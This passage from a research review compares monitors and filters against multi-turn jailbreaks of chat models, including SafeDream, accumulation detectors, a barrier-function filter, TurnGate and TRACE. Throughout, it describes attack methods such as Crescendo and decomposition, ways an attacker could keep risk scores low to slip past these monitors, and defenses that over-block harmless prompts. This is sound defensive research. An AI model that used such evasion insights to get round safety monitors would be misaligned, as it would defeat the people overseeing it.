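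The auditors did not adapt their prompts to the monitor. An attacker who knew the defense could have used the same prompts and done at least as well, so the version that Pratap and colleagues built is broken. This conclusion does not apply to the monitor that Yueh-Han and colleagues designed.

### SafeDream and the look-ahead step

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to a score based on the chat model's internal activations rather than the wording of a turn. The monitor takes the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, just before the model replies and compresses them into 69 numbers, five of which measure directions linked to refusal. A small network turns these numbers into a risk between 0 and 1. The increment is the log-odds of that risk minus its average in harmless conversations. This could detect a politely worded attack that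 has already begun to weaken the model's refusals.

The look-ahead step begins when the running total is high but still below the threshold. A second small network, trained to predict how the 69 numbers change after each user message, then simulates 16 three-turn continuations of the conversation. Eight use messages drawn at random from past attacks, and eight use messages from harmless conversations. If the total climbs much higher in the attack continuations than in the harmless ones, the monitor raises the alarm immediately. The simulation uses only the compressed numbers, so the chat model generates no text and the step takes less than a tenth of a second.

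The team measures earliness by the lead, the number of turns between the alarm and the first harmful reply. On XGuard-Train, a collection of about 30,000 multi-turn attacks, SafeDream caught 88.7% of attacks with an average lead of 1.11 turns and flagged 7.9% of harmless conversations. On two smaller collections the leads were 1.20 and 1.06, with false positive rates of 6.6% and 8.0%. Removing parts of the system on XGuard-Train shows what each one does:

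| Version | Attacks caught | False positive rate | Lead in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| Without look-ahead | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 |
| Without the running total | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 |
| Look-ahead with attack futures only | 86.2% | 25.6% | 1.01 |

Without the running total, the monitor caught more attacks and caught them sooner, but it also flagged nearly twice as many harmless conversations. Comparing against harmless continuations is even more important for preventing false alarms, because almost any conversation looks dangerous if one imagines it continuing with an attacker's messages.

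The lead depends heavily on what counts as a harmful reply. Yan and colleagues used three automatic judges and counted the harm as starting at the first reply that at least two of them flagged. If one judge is enough, the average lead on XGuard-Train drops from 1.11 to −1.53, so the alarm comes about a turn and a half after the first flagged reply. SafeDream still beat the four competing methods, all of which did worse under this stricter definition, but the claim that it warns before the harm holds only under the two-judge definition. The formula also assigns no lead to attacks that the monitor never notices, about one in nine.

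The false positive rates probably also make the system look better than it is. GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations on the same topics as the attacks, which is a sensible control, but the team regenerated any conversation in which one of the judges flagged a turn. Real users' legitimate questions on sensitive subjects would not be filtered this way.

SafeDream's running total also tends to drift upward over long harmless conversations. The total cannot fall below zero, so the increments should average below zero on harmless turns to keep it low. SafeDream subtracts only the harmless average, which leaves the increments averaging about zero, and chance variation then tends to push the total up. The attacks in XGuard-Train average about five turns, too few to test whether this drift causes false alarms after fifty.

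SafeDream was not tested against attackers who knew about it. Yan and colleagues took the attack conversations from published collections and used different portions of the same collections for training and testing. An attacker who keeps the running total low would also never trigger the look-ahead, which starts only once the evidence has begun to build. The team tested a single chat model and concedes that unfamiliar kinds of attack may require retraining.

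Besides the weighted sum of their three quantities, Mishra and colleagues tested a small recurrent network, which learns from examples how to carry evidence from turn to turn. After training only on artificial conversations, it reached an AUC of 0.919 on 972 conversations by people. The harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections, though, so differences in style may explain part of that score. When the team left one of five attack families out of the training data and tested on it, the AUC averaged about 0.65, which suggests that a learned accumulator mostly recognizes patterns of buildup it was trained on.

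### How weak a signal accumulation can recover

In *Amplify, Don't Create*, Corll (2026) isolates the question the audit raised of whether adding up scores can reveal an attack when each event scores low. The attacker targets a tool-using agent with prompt injection, scattering several mild instructions over the agent's work instead of planting one blatant one. A fixed detector scores each event from 0 to 1 and on its own would raise an alarm at 0.50. The running total follows the cumulative-sum rule, adding each event's score minus the median score of harmless events.

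That median was about 0.43 in the main experiments, so the running total helps only with instructions that score between about 0.43 and 0.50. Four planted instructions that score 0.47 each add 0.16 to the total. Instructions that score 0.42 add nothing, no matter how many there are, and the detector on its own catches those that score 0.50.

To avoid a circular test, Corll let the program that wrote the planted instructions query a stand-in judge of a different type, but never the detector itself. Another model checked that each instruction corresponded to an action the agent carried out, so that an attack could not keep the risk total low by having no effect. For comparison, Corll inserted equal numbers of harmless passages into other runs and measured how much the insertions raised each run's total.

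Adding up risk across turns helped on tasks where the attacker wants the agent to copy a code repository to an outside address. The rise in the total risk score separated attacks from harmless insertions with an AUC of 0.708. The rise in the highest single score had an AUC of 0.417, so the separation came from several mild events rather than one conspicuous event. The evidence is thin, with four attacks and six harmless insertions, and two of the insertions raised the total more than two of the attacks did.

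On a broader range of actions, such as downloading files, the three attacks that qualified added zero to the total. The AUC was 0.167, worse than guessing. The detector scored nearly every action around 0.42, harmful or not, and Corll found no value between 0.25 and 0.50 to subtract that would give the attacks higher totals than ordinary use. Corll calls accumulation a "margin amplifier" because it can enlarge a small difference between attacks and ordinary use but cannot create one if the detector finds none. The audit's monitor, whose totals stayed flat on polite requests, seems to have failed in the same way on a larger scale.

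A separate comparison used nine attacks that were not designed to be spread out over a run, along with 40 harmless runs. Scoring single events gave an AUC of 0.766, the running total gave 0.858, and the highest single score in each run gave 0.828. The last two are too close to tell apart with so few runs. Most of the benefit against these attacks came from looking at the whole run, and the running total added little beyond the highest single score.

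Corll could not resolve the question by running more models, because only three repository tasks fit the design, and four models on three tasks do not give twelve independent results. The attack program was stronger than a fixed set of prompts because it kept revising its instructions to avoid drawing attention, but it did not learn from the detector's decisions. The study also sets no working false positive rate for the total risk score. Corll presents the work as a study of a mechanism, not a deployable detector, and it is untested as a defense.

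## A learned safety boundary for dialogue, retested by other researchers

Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, train small neural networks to compress everything the user has asked so far into one list of numbers. They judge each new message against that list instead of adding up scores for individual turns. The approach comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping machines in safe states. Two other teams have since tested the defense against attacks they chose, and it did much worse than in the original paper's main results.

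### A conversation as a moving point

A sentence-embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, here 768 of them, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The defense computes this list for each user message and calls it u_k, where k is the number of the turn. It also keeps a state x, another 768 numbers, which starts at zero and changes with every message:

x_k = f(x_(k−1), u_k), with x_0 = 0.

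The state is a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and the conversation moves it. The function f is a small neural network. To train it, Hu and colleagues add another network, g, that has to predict the embedding z of the chat model's reply:

z_k = g(x_k, u_k).

Training makes the predictions match the real replies as closely as possible, so the state has to keep whatever in the earlier messages helps predict the next reply.

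After training, the defense computes its state x_k from the user's messages alone, so the state after five messages is the same whether the chat model answered all five or refused them. The same filter can therefore work in front of any chat model, but it can't detect that a particular model has started to comply with an attack. Hu and colleagues trained the networks only on conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo and concede that performance may drop on models that differ greatly from it. The state also resets to zero in every new conversation, so nothing accumulates across sessions.

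### The barrier function and its condition

A third network estimates how harmful the next reply will be. For the training data, GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as unsafe. Given the state and the new message, the network assigns a probability to each of the five scores. The safety predictor h is the probability of the unsafe score minus that of the likeliest safe one:

h(x_(k−1), u_k) = p(5) − max(p(1), p(2), p(3), p(4)).

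Suppose the probabilities for scores 1 to 5 are 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. Then h = 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05, and the positive sign means that "unsafe" is the most likely label, even though its probability is only 30%.

In control theory, a barrier function gives every state of a system a number, and a negative number means that the system is safe and can remain so. A car racing toward a wall ten meters away has not hit anything yet, but no braking will prevent the crash, so its state is already on the wrong side of the barrier. Similarly, a conversation may contain only acceptable replies and still have reached a point where one more ordinary-looking message would get the forbidden answer. Hu and colleagues define their neural barrier function as

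φ_k(x) = max_û h(x, û) + η,

where û ranges over all messages that a user could reasonably send next and η is a safety margin of zero or more. A state is in the safe set if φ_k(x) < 0, which means that the network expects a safe reply even to the worst of those messages. To keep the conversation in the safe set, two inequalities must hold at every turn:

φ_k(x_(k−1)) < 0 and max_û φ_(k+1)(f(x_(k−1), û)) < 0.

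The left condition rules out an unsafe reply now, and the right one requires the conversation to remain in a safe state whatever the user sends now.

Hu and colleagues prove that a conversation meeting both conditions throughout cannot end in a jailbreak. The proof treats the network's predicted label as the true one, so it is only as good as the predictor. It also needs a maximum over all reasonable messages, which nobody can compute. To get around this, they assume that the attacker always sends the message with the highest h, taking the current turn and the next one into account. The maximum then disappears and the conditions become

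h(x_(k−1), u_k) < −η and h(f(x_(k−1), u_k), u_(k+1)) < −η,

which anyone can check on a recorded conversation. But this describes an attacker who always picks the message that the predictor finds most suspicious. Someone trying to get past the filter would want a message that scores low and still gets a harmful reply, and the guarantee doesn't cover that person.

In use, the filter drops a message if h(x_(k−1), u_k) + η ≥ 0 and lets it through otherwise. The look-ahead condition matters only in training, where Hu and colleagues penalize violations of it. They exempt the last three turns of each conversation, when it may already be too late to stop an attack. This training seems to help. With GPT-3.5-turbo and η = 0, the attack method Crescendo succeeded on 56.0% of goals without a filter and on 43.0% with the complete one. Removing the training term for either inequality raised the rate to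 55.5%.

### The authors' results and the choice of margin

The team generated the training data by running four automated attack methods on 1,000 harmful goals. Crescendo opens with harmless questions and escalates by building on the model's replies. ActorAttack approaches the goal through harmless questions about related people and things. Opposite-day and Acronym automate tactics from Li and colleagues' study of human testers. The four methods produced 5,327 conversations, of which 2,254 ended in a jailbreak. Hu and colleagues left Acronym out of the tests because it succeeded in 881 of its 1,000 conversations, often in a single turn.

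The tests used 200 other goals, from HarmBench, and gave the attacker at most eight turns. GPT-4o was again the judge. The results for GPT-4o as the target show how much depends on η:

| GPT-4o as target | No filter | η = 0 | η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, ActorAttack | 60.0% | 21.0% | 3.5% |
| ASR, Crescendo | 56.5% | 48.5% | 26.0% |
| ASR, Opposite-day | 72.5% | 64.5% | 32.5% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (exam questions) | 87.0% | 85.1% | 62.7% |
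| MT-Bench (conversation quality, 1 to 10) | 9.35 | 9.23 | 8.77 |

The paper's main results for commercial models all use η = 0.001. At that setting the filter also cut the ASR substantially on GPT-3.5-turbo, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where Crescendo's ASR fell from 21.5% to 12.0%. The main table also reports MT-Bench scores and the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. GPT-4o's refusal rate on XSTest rose only from 0.4% to 2.6%.

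The MMLU scores for these models, which appear in the appendix, are much worse. The evaluators counted every blocked answer as wrong, so the drop from 87.0% to 62.7% means that the filter blocked about 28% of the exam questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. At η = 0 it blocked about 2% of them. Hu and colleagues explain that the strict filter blocks general-knowledge questions because they come without context and are unlike anything it has seen. This is not surprising, since all of its training conversations were attacks.

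Although h can range from −1 to 1, about a quarter of the correctly answered exam questions must have scored between −0.001 and 0, because they passed at one setting and not at the other. In a sample conversation that Hu and colleagues print, the blocked message scored 0.0002 and its permitted replacement scored −0.0009. The training penalties probably cause this crowding, since they stop pushing down the scores of safe messages once those scores fall below zero. The defense is hard to tune because changing the margin by 0.001 moves the false positive rate between 2% and 28%.

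How the filter compares with ordinary safety training also depends on η. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to refuse the training attacks. The fine-tuned model had a lower ASR than the filter at η = 0 against ActorAttack (7.0% vs. 12.0%) and Crescendo (26.5% vs. 36.0%), but a higher one against Opposite-day (44.0% vs. 31.0%). At η = 0.001, the filter had a lower ASR than the fine-tuned model against all three attacks, but MMLU accuracy was 46.7%, compared with 63.3% after fine-tuning.

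### Attacks outside the training data

All of these tests used new goals but familiar attack methods. An automated method tends to open or escalate in a typical way, and a classifier can learn to recognize these patterns instead of the harm. Mishra and colleagues' learned accumulator, for example, was much less accurate on an attack family missing from its training data. A real attacker might not use any of the four methods, so results on unseen families are better evidence of how the filter would perform in service.

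Hu and colleagues ran such a test by training the predictor without ActorAttack and Opposite-day. On Llama-3-8B, the defense still reduced ActorAttack's success rate from 42.5% to 17.5% of goals and Opposite-day's from 40.5% to 15.0%. With full training, ActorAttack succeeded on 12.0% of goals at η = 0 and 4.0% at η = 0.001, while Opposite-day succeeded on 31.0% and 15.0%. Protection was therefore weaker against ActorAttack without full training, but no weaker against Opposite-day. The paper does not state η for the test without these attacks, so it is unclear how much protection was lost.

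They also tried Red Queen, a multi-turn attack absent from the training data. At η = 0.001 the filter lowered its ASR, but it worked better in short conversations than in long ones, which is a weakness because attackers can spread a request over more turns. Another test used conversations by Li and colleagues' human testers, each condensed into a single message. On GPT-4o the ASR fell from 76.7% to 20.1%, again at the margin that blocks a large share of exam questions. Condensing the conversations also removes the history that the state is meant to track.

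The paper contains one test that it calls adaptive. At each turn of a Crescendo attack on GPT-3.5-turbo, the attacker drew three candidate messages and sent the one with the highest h. The ASR rose from 43.0% to 43.5%, a difference of one goal in 200. This choice of message follows from the theory, which treats the message with the highest h as the worst. But it's close to the opposite of an attack on the filter, because that message is also the most likely to be blocked. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes known attack strategies and that stronger attackers could get around the filter.

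### Temporal Context Awareness

Temporal Context Awareness (TCA), which Kulkarni and Namer proposed in 2025, carries risk forward as a score, which is simpler than a learned state. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), a paper on a rival defense, describes TCA as reassessing the risk of the whole conversation at each turn, and lists it among defenses that reduce a conversation to one number. The paper also cites an analysis concluding that an average of per-turn risks cannot be sufficient at any threshold. A score is at least easier to inspect than a learned state of 768 numbers with no individual meaning.

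### Two comparisons by other teams

*D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares both defenses with its own, which rewrites the chat model's replies. The tests used five attack methods on 159 HarmBench goals, with GPT-4o as the target. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trains the chat model to reason about the conversation before it answers. It also tests the barrier function on Llama-3.1-8B, using seven attack methods and 120 goals from HarmBench and JailbreakBench.

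| Attack method | GPT-4o, no defense | GPT-4o, barrier function | GPT-4o, TCA | Llama-3.1-8B, no defense | Llama-3.1-8B, barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 81.8% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% | 60.0% |
| ActorAttack or ActorBreaker | 37.1% | 28.9% | 34.0% | 45.0% | 7.5% |
| Chain of Attack | 75.5% | 64.2% | 73.6% | 98.3% | 87.4% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 24.1% | 17.7% | 19.5% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
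| X-Teaming | 73.0% | 64.8% | 67.7% | 90.8% | 85.8% |
| ICON | – | – | – | 86.7% | 7.5% |
| AMA | – | – | – | 48.3% | 31.7% |
| Average | 58.3% | 50.2% | 54.2% | 74.9% | 50.6% |

ActorBreaker, which Gong and colleagues used, comes from the same researchers as ActorAttack. On the five methods that both teams ran, the barrier function lowered the average ASR on Llama-3.1-8B from 77.8% to 63.0%, so ICON accounts for much of its better overall result there.

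Whether a method was in the training data doesn't explain how well the filter stopped it. The filter did little to stop Crescendo on either model, even though Crescendo was in the training data, and it stopped nearly all ICON attacks, which were not. ICON wraps the harmful request in an authoritative-sounding frame, which may put its messages in a distinctive part of the embedding space, but neither paper tests this. Miah and colleagues conclude that the barrier carries over to some styles of attack but not others. An attacker who is free to choose the method would use one that works.

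They also measured the attacker's effort per success by dividing the average number of turns or attempts per goal by the ASR. Compared with the undefended model, a success against the barrier function took 31 times as much effort with ICON and 6.5 times as much with ActorAttack, but only 1.2 times as much with X-Teaming and 1.1 times as much with Chain of Attack.

TCA reduced attack success less than the barrier function did on every method that Gong and colleagues tried. Its largest effect was on Crescendo, where it prevented attacks from succeeding on about nine of the 159 goals. On Chain of Attack it did so on about three. Three guard models that judge each exchange separately had average ASRs from 40.4% to 48.1%, lower than either conversation-level defense. One likely reason is that these models also check the replies. Gong and colleagues give no false positive rates for any of these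 defenses, so the guard models may also have blocked more harmless requests.

That result seems to clash with a test by Hu and colleagues in which their filter recognized harmful prompts better than Llama Guard, with an F1 of 0.81 against 0.67 on HarmBench. But in that test they counted a prompt as harmless only if the network's predicted score was 1, while the filter in use also passes scores of 2, 3 and 4.

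### Whether the retests were fair

Miah and colleagues used the trained filter that Hu and colleagues had released and set η to 0. Hu and colleagues had trained the filter at that value and used it as one of their two main test settings. They had also applied the filter to models and attacks it was not trained on. They could object that η = 0.001 gives far more protection, but that stricter setting would also make the model answer fewer harmless prompts fully. Even at η = 0, the share of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered fully on PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, fell from 93.2% to 82.5%.

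The retest's results are also similar to the original paper's when both use the same margin. At η = 0, the filter removed 20% of Crescendo's successes on Llama-3-8B in Hu and colleagues' paper and 19% on Llama-3.1-8B in Miah and colleagues' retest. For ActorAttack, it removed 72% and 83%, respectively. The filter looks worse in the retest mainly because the attacks there were stronger to begin with and because the original paper's main table shows the stricter setting.

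Gong and colleagues write that they followed the original settings for every defense, but for the barrier function that could mean either η = 0 or η = 0.001. In their test on GPT-4o, the filter removed 8% of Crescendo's successes. Hu and colleagues had reported 14% at η = 0 and 54% at η = 0.001 on the same model, so the retest probably used η = 0. Gong and colleagues also rebuilt the attacks to a common pattern, which may explain the remaining difference. A judge model scores each reply, and if the chat model refuses or the score is poor, another model rewrites the message and tries again. Both retesting teams were promoting a competing defense and had little reason to look for settings that would favor this one.

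None of the attackers in either comparison knew about the barrier function or TCA. At most they learned that a message had failed and tried another, as they would after any refusal. Gong and colleagues tested attackers who knew about a defense only for D-Judge. Attackers who merely retried still kept most of their success against TCA and the barrier function at η = 0, so the tests by outside researchers are enough to count both as broken. The barrier function at η = 0.001 is untested against adaptive attackers, since the original paper's one adaptive test used η = 0 and did not try to evade the filter.

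## Monitors that decide which reply would complete the harm

The barrier function takes only the user's messages as input, so it has to estimate what the chat model will write. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents TurnGate, a monitor that holds back the actual reply while it decides whether the user may see it. TRACE, the defense that Miah and colleagues compared with the barrier function, makes a similar judgment before the chat model writes its reply.

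### The same questions with different answers

Suppose the employee from the opening example already knows when the northern office's lease ends and that the office isn't hiring. She now asks where its equipment will go in the spring. The assistant might reply that the facilities team arranges all moves, which tells her nothing new. Or it might name another office and a moving date, which tells her the northern office is closing. Her messages are identical in both cases, so a monitor that reads only requests has to block both replies or pass both. It therefore turns away more harmless users or misses more attacks than a monitor that also reads the replies.

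TurnGate reads the conversation so far, the new request and the candidate reply, then either allows the reply or replaces it with a refusal. In the paper's setup, blocking a reply also ends the conversation, a simplification that Shen and colleagues describe as a proof of concept.

The reply that TurnGate should block is the one at the closure turn, t*:

t* = min { t : Suff(x_t, g) = 1 }

Here x_t is everything TurnGate reads at turn t, g is a harmful goal, and Suff equals 1 if the information in x_t would be enough for a capable person to achieve g. If Suff never equals 1, t* is infinite, as in every harmless conversation. An ideal monitor passes every reply before t* and blocks the one at t*. Even an attacker gets answers before t*, because a harmless user could have had the same conversation up to that point.

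The definition counts only information in the dialogue. If the employee learns the lease date from a colleague, the conversation alone may never be sufficient, even though she ends up with the whole answer. The definition also depends on who counts as "capable", since an expert needs fewer pieces than a novice and would reach closure sooner. Suff is defined for a given goal, but the monitor has to infer from the conversation whether there is a harmful goal at all.

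### How training rewards good timing

Shen and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and fine-tuned it on conversations with a label at every turn. Then they improved it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards its decisions earn:

| Decision | Before the closure turn | At the closure turn | In a harmless conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Reward | Large penalty (a miss) | Reward |
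| Block | Penalty that shrinks as closure approaches | Reward | Penalty |

Suppose the reply at turn 4 would complete the harm. The monitor earns 1 point for each earlier reply it passes and 1 point for blocking the fourth. It loses 5 points for a miss and 1 − t/4 points for blocking at an earlier turn t. Blocking at turn 4 scores 4 points, while blocking at turn 2 scores 0.5 (1 point for the first turn minus the 0.5 penalty). Never blocking scores −2 (3 points minus 5). If the penalty for a miss were only 1 point, never blocking would score 2, more than blocking at turn 2. The size of the penalties therefore determines how cautious the monitor becomes.

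The rewards help TurnGate limit refusals of harmless conversations. Its training data also helps because half of the conversations in it are harmless ones on the same subjects as the attacks.

### Recorded attacks and their harmless counterparts

The team built the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset, which contains 16,000 conversations. An automated attacker, which several of the same researchers had published earlier, pursued 200 harmful goals in chemistry and 200 in cybersecurity. It asked questions that each looked harmless on their own, read the answers, and backtracked when a line of questioning failed. The search stopped once an evaluator judged the dialogue sufficient for the goal, and the team labeled that turn t*. The team ran the search 20 times per goal. It also used the same program to gather information on 400 harmless questions with the same technical vocabulary.

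These harmless conversations test whether a monitor overreacts to a topic, but they are not matched benign requests, because the harmless user wants something different from the attacker. One published example is a sociological discussion of drug trafficking that never turns practical. A chemist with an honest need for the information the attacker wants would also reach the closure turn, and an ideal TurnGate would block them.

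On the project page, *TurnGate* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the team reports results for the part of the dataset it had kept for testing:

| Monitor | Harmless conversations blocked | Attacks missed | Attacks blocked early | Attacks blocked at closure | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.2 with a plain prompt | 17.4% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% | 0.288 |
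| Yueh-Han and colleagues' monitor, with GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 0.516 |
| Qwen3-4B, labels per conversation | 39.1% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% | 0.568 |
| Qwen3-4B, labels per turn | 7.0% | 73.8% | 9.8% | 16.3% | 0.361 |
| Qwen3-4B, reweighted labels per turn | 16.0% | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% | 0.610 |
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 0.699 |

This nonstandard F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of harmless conversations left alone and a timing score. The timing score gives full credit for a block at closure and partial credit for an earlier one. For example, a block at turn 2 gets half credit when closure is at turn 4.

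Llama Guard caught almost nothing here, while similar guard models did fairly well in Gong and colleagues' comparison. This is probably because most attacks in that comparison end in a reply that is prohibited by itself, whereas the ones here are closer to decomposition attacks. Yueh-Han and colleagues' monitor also did much worse here than when Pramod and colleagues retested it on its original data. That may be partly because it reads only the requests, but the attacks here were also harder, since each had already succeeded against a commercial model.

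For Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning let TurnGate miss fewer than half as many attacks as the model trained on reweighted labels, while blocking about the same share of harmless conversations. Most of that gain came from early blocks, which rose by 13 percentage points, while blocks at closure rose by 7. *Experimental Evaluation* (2026), also on the project's website, gives an average timing error of 1.02 turns over the attacks TurnGate blocked. Since half of those blocks were exactly on time, the early ones came about two turns too soon on average. An early block stops the attack, but it would also stop a harmless user who asks the same opening questions, which is part of the reason the false positive rate is 16.6%.

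The abstract calls this over-refusal low, and it is low compared with most of the monitors in the table that catch a substantial share of attacks. The same rate would be far too high for general traffic, but ordinary conversations look much less like attacks than the test conversations do and would presumably trigger fewer blocks.

### Subjects and attackers outside the training data

TurnGate was less accurate on subjects it had not trained on. A version trained only on chemistry reached an F1 of 0.543 on cybersecurity, and one trained only on cybersecurity reached 0.578 on chemistry, where it blocked 26.1% of harmless conversations. A prompt-based monitor called Intention Analysis had lower F1 scores on both subjects, 0.435 and 0.481, but blocked only 10.6% of the harmless chemistry conversations.

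The team also ran live tests, in which the attacker talked to a chat model protected by TurnGate. The attacker chose its next question based on which replies came through, and could take another route after a block. It had one, three or five iterations. Some tests used goals from public benchmarks with more than 12 categories of harm that were absent from training. Others replaced GPT-5.2, the chat model behind the training data, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, or used a different attack program.

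According to *Experimental Evaluation*, TurnGate kept the attack success rate below that of every baseline as the attacker's budget grew. Shen and colleagues report reductions of up to 45% for goals about illegal goods and up to 40% for physical harm. It is unclear from the page whether these are percentage points or shares of the original rate. If they are shares, more than half of the attacks that would have worked without TurnGate still worked with it, even in the best category.

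This test is adaptive but not severe. The attacker learned from blocks, but it was a general-purpose program that did not use knowledge of how TurnGate works, and in most of the tests it was the same kind of program that had generated the training data. An attacker could also retry in new conversations, which TurnGate judges separately. If TurnGate misses 17.7% of attacks and its errors are independent, at least one of five attacks like those in the dataset would get through 62% of the time (1 − 0.823⁵). The errors are probably not independent, because conversations about the same goal resemble one another, so the true figure is likely lower.

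TurnGate is most fairly described as partial protection, since it doesn't fit neatly into any of the three verdicts. It reduced attack success in its developers' own adaptive tests, so it is neither broken nor untested. But it misses more than a sixth of recorded attacks and blocks a sixth of similar harmless conversations, so it hasn't held in the sense of a low ASR at an acceptable false positive rate.

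### How far ahead the training has to look

TurnGate's training gives each decision credit or blame for everything that happens later in the conversation. In the example with closure at turn 4, suppose the monitor correctly passes three replies and then misses the fourth. The signal for its correct decision at turn 3 is 1 − 5 = −4, and the signals for turns 2 and 1 are −3 and −2.

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested in October 2026 whether this long reach is necessary. They are not part of the TurnGate team, and two of them also worked on the rival defense D-Judge. They trained eight copies of the monitor from the same starting point and changed only the number of later turns, K, whose rewards could affect a decision. With K = 0, a correct pass at turn 3 earns its 1 point whatever happens at turn 4. The signal at turn i is

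A_i = r_i + r_(i+1) + … + r_(i+K),

where r_i is the reward at turn i and the sum stops at the end of the conversation.

TurnGate normally blocks when its estimated probability for blocking exceeds 0.5. At that threshold, the copies with a longer reach generally did better. The researchers then chose the best threshold for each copy on separate validation data, and the advantage all but disappeared:

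| Later turns that count (K) | Threshold | Harmless conversations blocked | Attacks missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.343 | 23.5% | 21.9% | 0.661 |
| 1 | 0.401 | 20.4% | 25.3% | 0.660 |
| 3 | 0.401 | 21.2% | 23.3% | 0.661 |
| All | 0.463 | 22.0% | 22.3% | 0.664 |
| All, original threshold | 0.500 | 18.2% | 30.6% | 0.644 |

Across all eight copies, the calibrated F1 had a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. The area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a copy ranks turns regardless of the threshold, was between 0.808 and 0.810. Training with a long reach apparently made the monitor more willing to block, as expected if it also penalizes correct early passes for later misses. It did not make the monitor noticeably better at telling the closure turn from other turns, and lowering the threshold has much the same effect as the long reach.

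The result shows that the monitor can learn roughly as well from the immediate consequence of each decision. It doesn't show that a monitor can ignore the history, because all the copies still read the whole dialogue. Wei and colleagues trained each copy only once, on one small model, and tested on recorded conversations.

The last row of the table also comes from an independent attempt to reproduce TurnGate. At the original threshold, Wei and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.644, against the published 0.699. They call the difference slight, which is fair for the F1, but their copy missed 30.6% of attacks where the original missed 17.7%, with a similar false positive rate. Since they retrained the monitor, the gap may come from ordinary variation between training runs, in which case the published miss rate is less certain than it looks.

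### Two explanations for the same conversation

Miah and colleagues (August 2026) train the chat model itself to write a structured assessment of the conversation, hidden from the user, before each answer. The model first lists manipulation cues, chosen from 11 types such as claims of authority and a gradual narrowing from general to specific questions. Then it makes the best case for both a harmless and an adversarial explanation of the user's purpose, and scores the plausibility of each from 1 to 10.

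The harmless explanation for the employee's questions is that she manages facilities and needs the information for her work, and the adversarial one is that she is piecing together a secret. After her first question, the harmless explanation is much more plausible, but after the third, both might score 6. Miah and colleagues keep the two scores separate because a single ratio would be the same for two well-supported explanations as for two poorly supported ones. They borrow the idea from Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method that Richards Heuer set out in a 1999 book for intelligence analysts. The method is meant to keep analysts from settling on one explanation and then collecting support for it.

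The model uses the two explanations to assign a risk score from 1 to 5, which determines its action. At 1 or 2 it answers fully, at 3 it answers in general terms, and at 4 or 5 it declines. The line between 3 and 4 depends on whether a natural, helpful answer to the current message would have to contain harmful material. This resembles TurnGate's test, except that TRACE has to predict the reply. TRACE also evaluates the reply alone, without combining it with what the user already knows. In a clean decomposition attack, TRACE should therefore normally go no higher than 3 and give vaguer answers, unless the pattern of questions makes the purpose obvious.

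The training data consist of 4,000 attack conversations from five automated methods, 2,400 ordinary conversations, and 600 harmless ones on sensitive topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the model assessments. After fine-tuning, the team used reinforcement learning with rewards for the correct risk score, the correct cues, and an answer that suits the situation. The penalty for a risk score one step too low is twice the penalty for one a step too high. Refusing a harmless request carries the same penalty as giving a harmful answer to it, so the model can't avoid a penalty by refusing. Longer answers to harmless requests earn somewhat more reward than very short ones, because without this the model drifted toward short answers with little content.

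### TRACE against its rivals

Miah and colleagues tested seven attack methods on 120 harmful goals, none of which they had used in training. They had trained TRACE on conversations from five of the methods, but not on Foot-in-the-Door or AMA. The table gives ASR separately for the two groups, along with the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts that each model answered fully:

| Defense on Llama-3.1-8B | ASR, five familiar methods | ASR, two unfamiliar methods | ASR, all seven | Harmless prompts answered fully |
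|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 64.6% | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, adapted to conversations | 64.7% | 31.2% | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| Barrier function | 49.6% | 53.0% | 50.6% | 87.5% |
| X-Guard | 50.0% | 30.4% | 44.4% | 87.5% |
| Self-Reminder, adapted to conversations | 48.3% | 33.0% | 44.0% | 61.1% |
| Red-Queen-Guard | 37.3% | 37.9% | 37.5% | 78.8% |
| STAIR | 35.2% | 22.1% | 31.4% | 53.1% |
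| TRACE | 12.5% | 19.6% | 14.5% | 93.3% |

"Familiar" means familiar to TRACE. Red-Queen-Guard and X-Guard are chat models that other researchers fine-tuned on multi-turn attacks. Red-Queen-Guard was fairly strong against some methods, but ICON, one of TRACE's training methods, succeeded against it on 80.0% of goals. STAIR trains a model to reason step by step about safety, but the model doesn't compare two explanations. Self-Reminder only adds safety instructions to the prompt.

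Much of TRACE's lead in ASR comes from the attack methods in its training. On the two methods not in its training, attackers succeeded on 47 of 240 goals against TRACE and 53 of 240 against STAIR, a difference that could easily be chance. TRACE's advantage is clearer on harmless prompts, where it fully answered as many as the undefended model did, while STAIR fully answered barely half. Reinforcement learning contributed a good deal to both results. After fine-tuning alone, TRACE had an average ASR of 29.0% and answered 90.1% of the harmless prompts.

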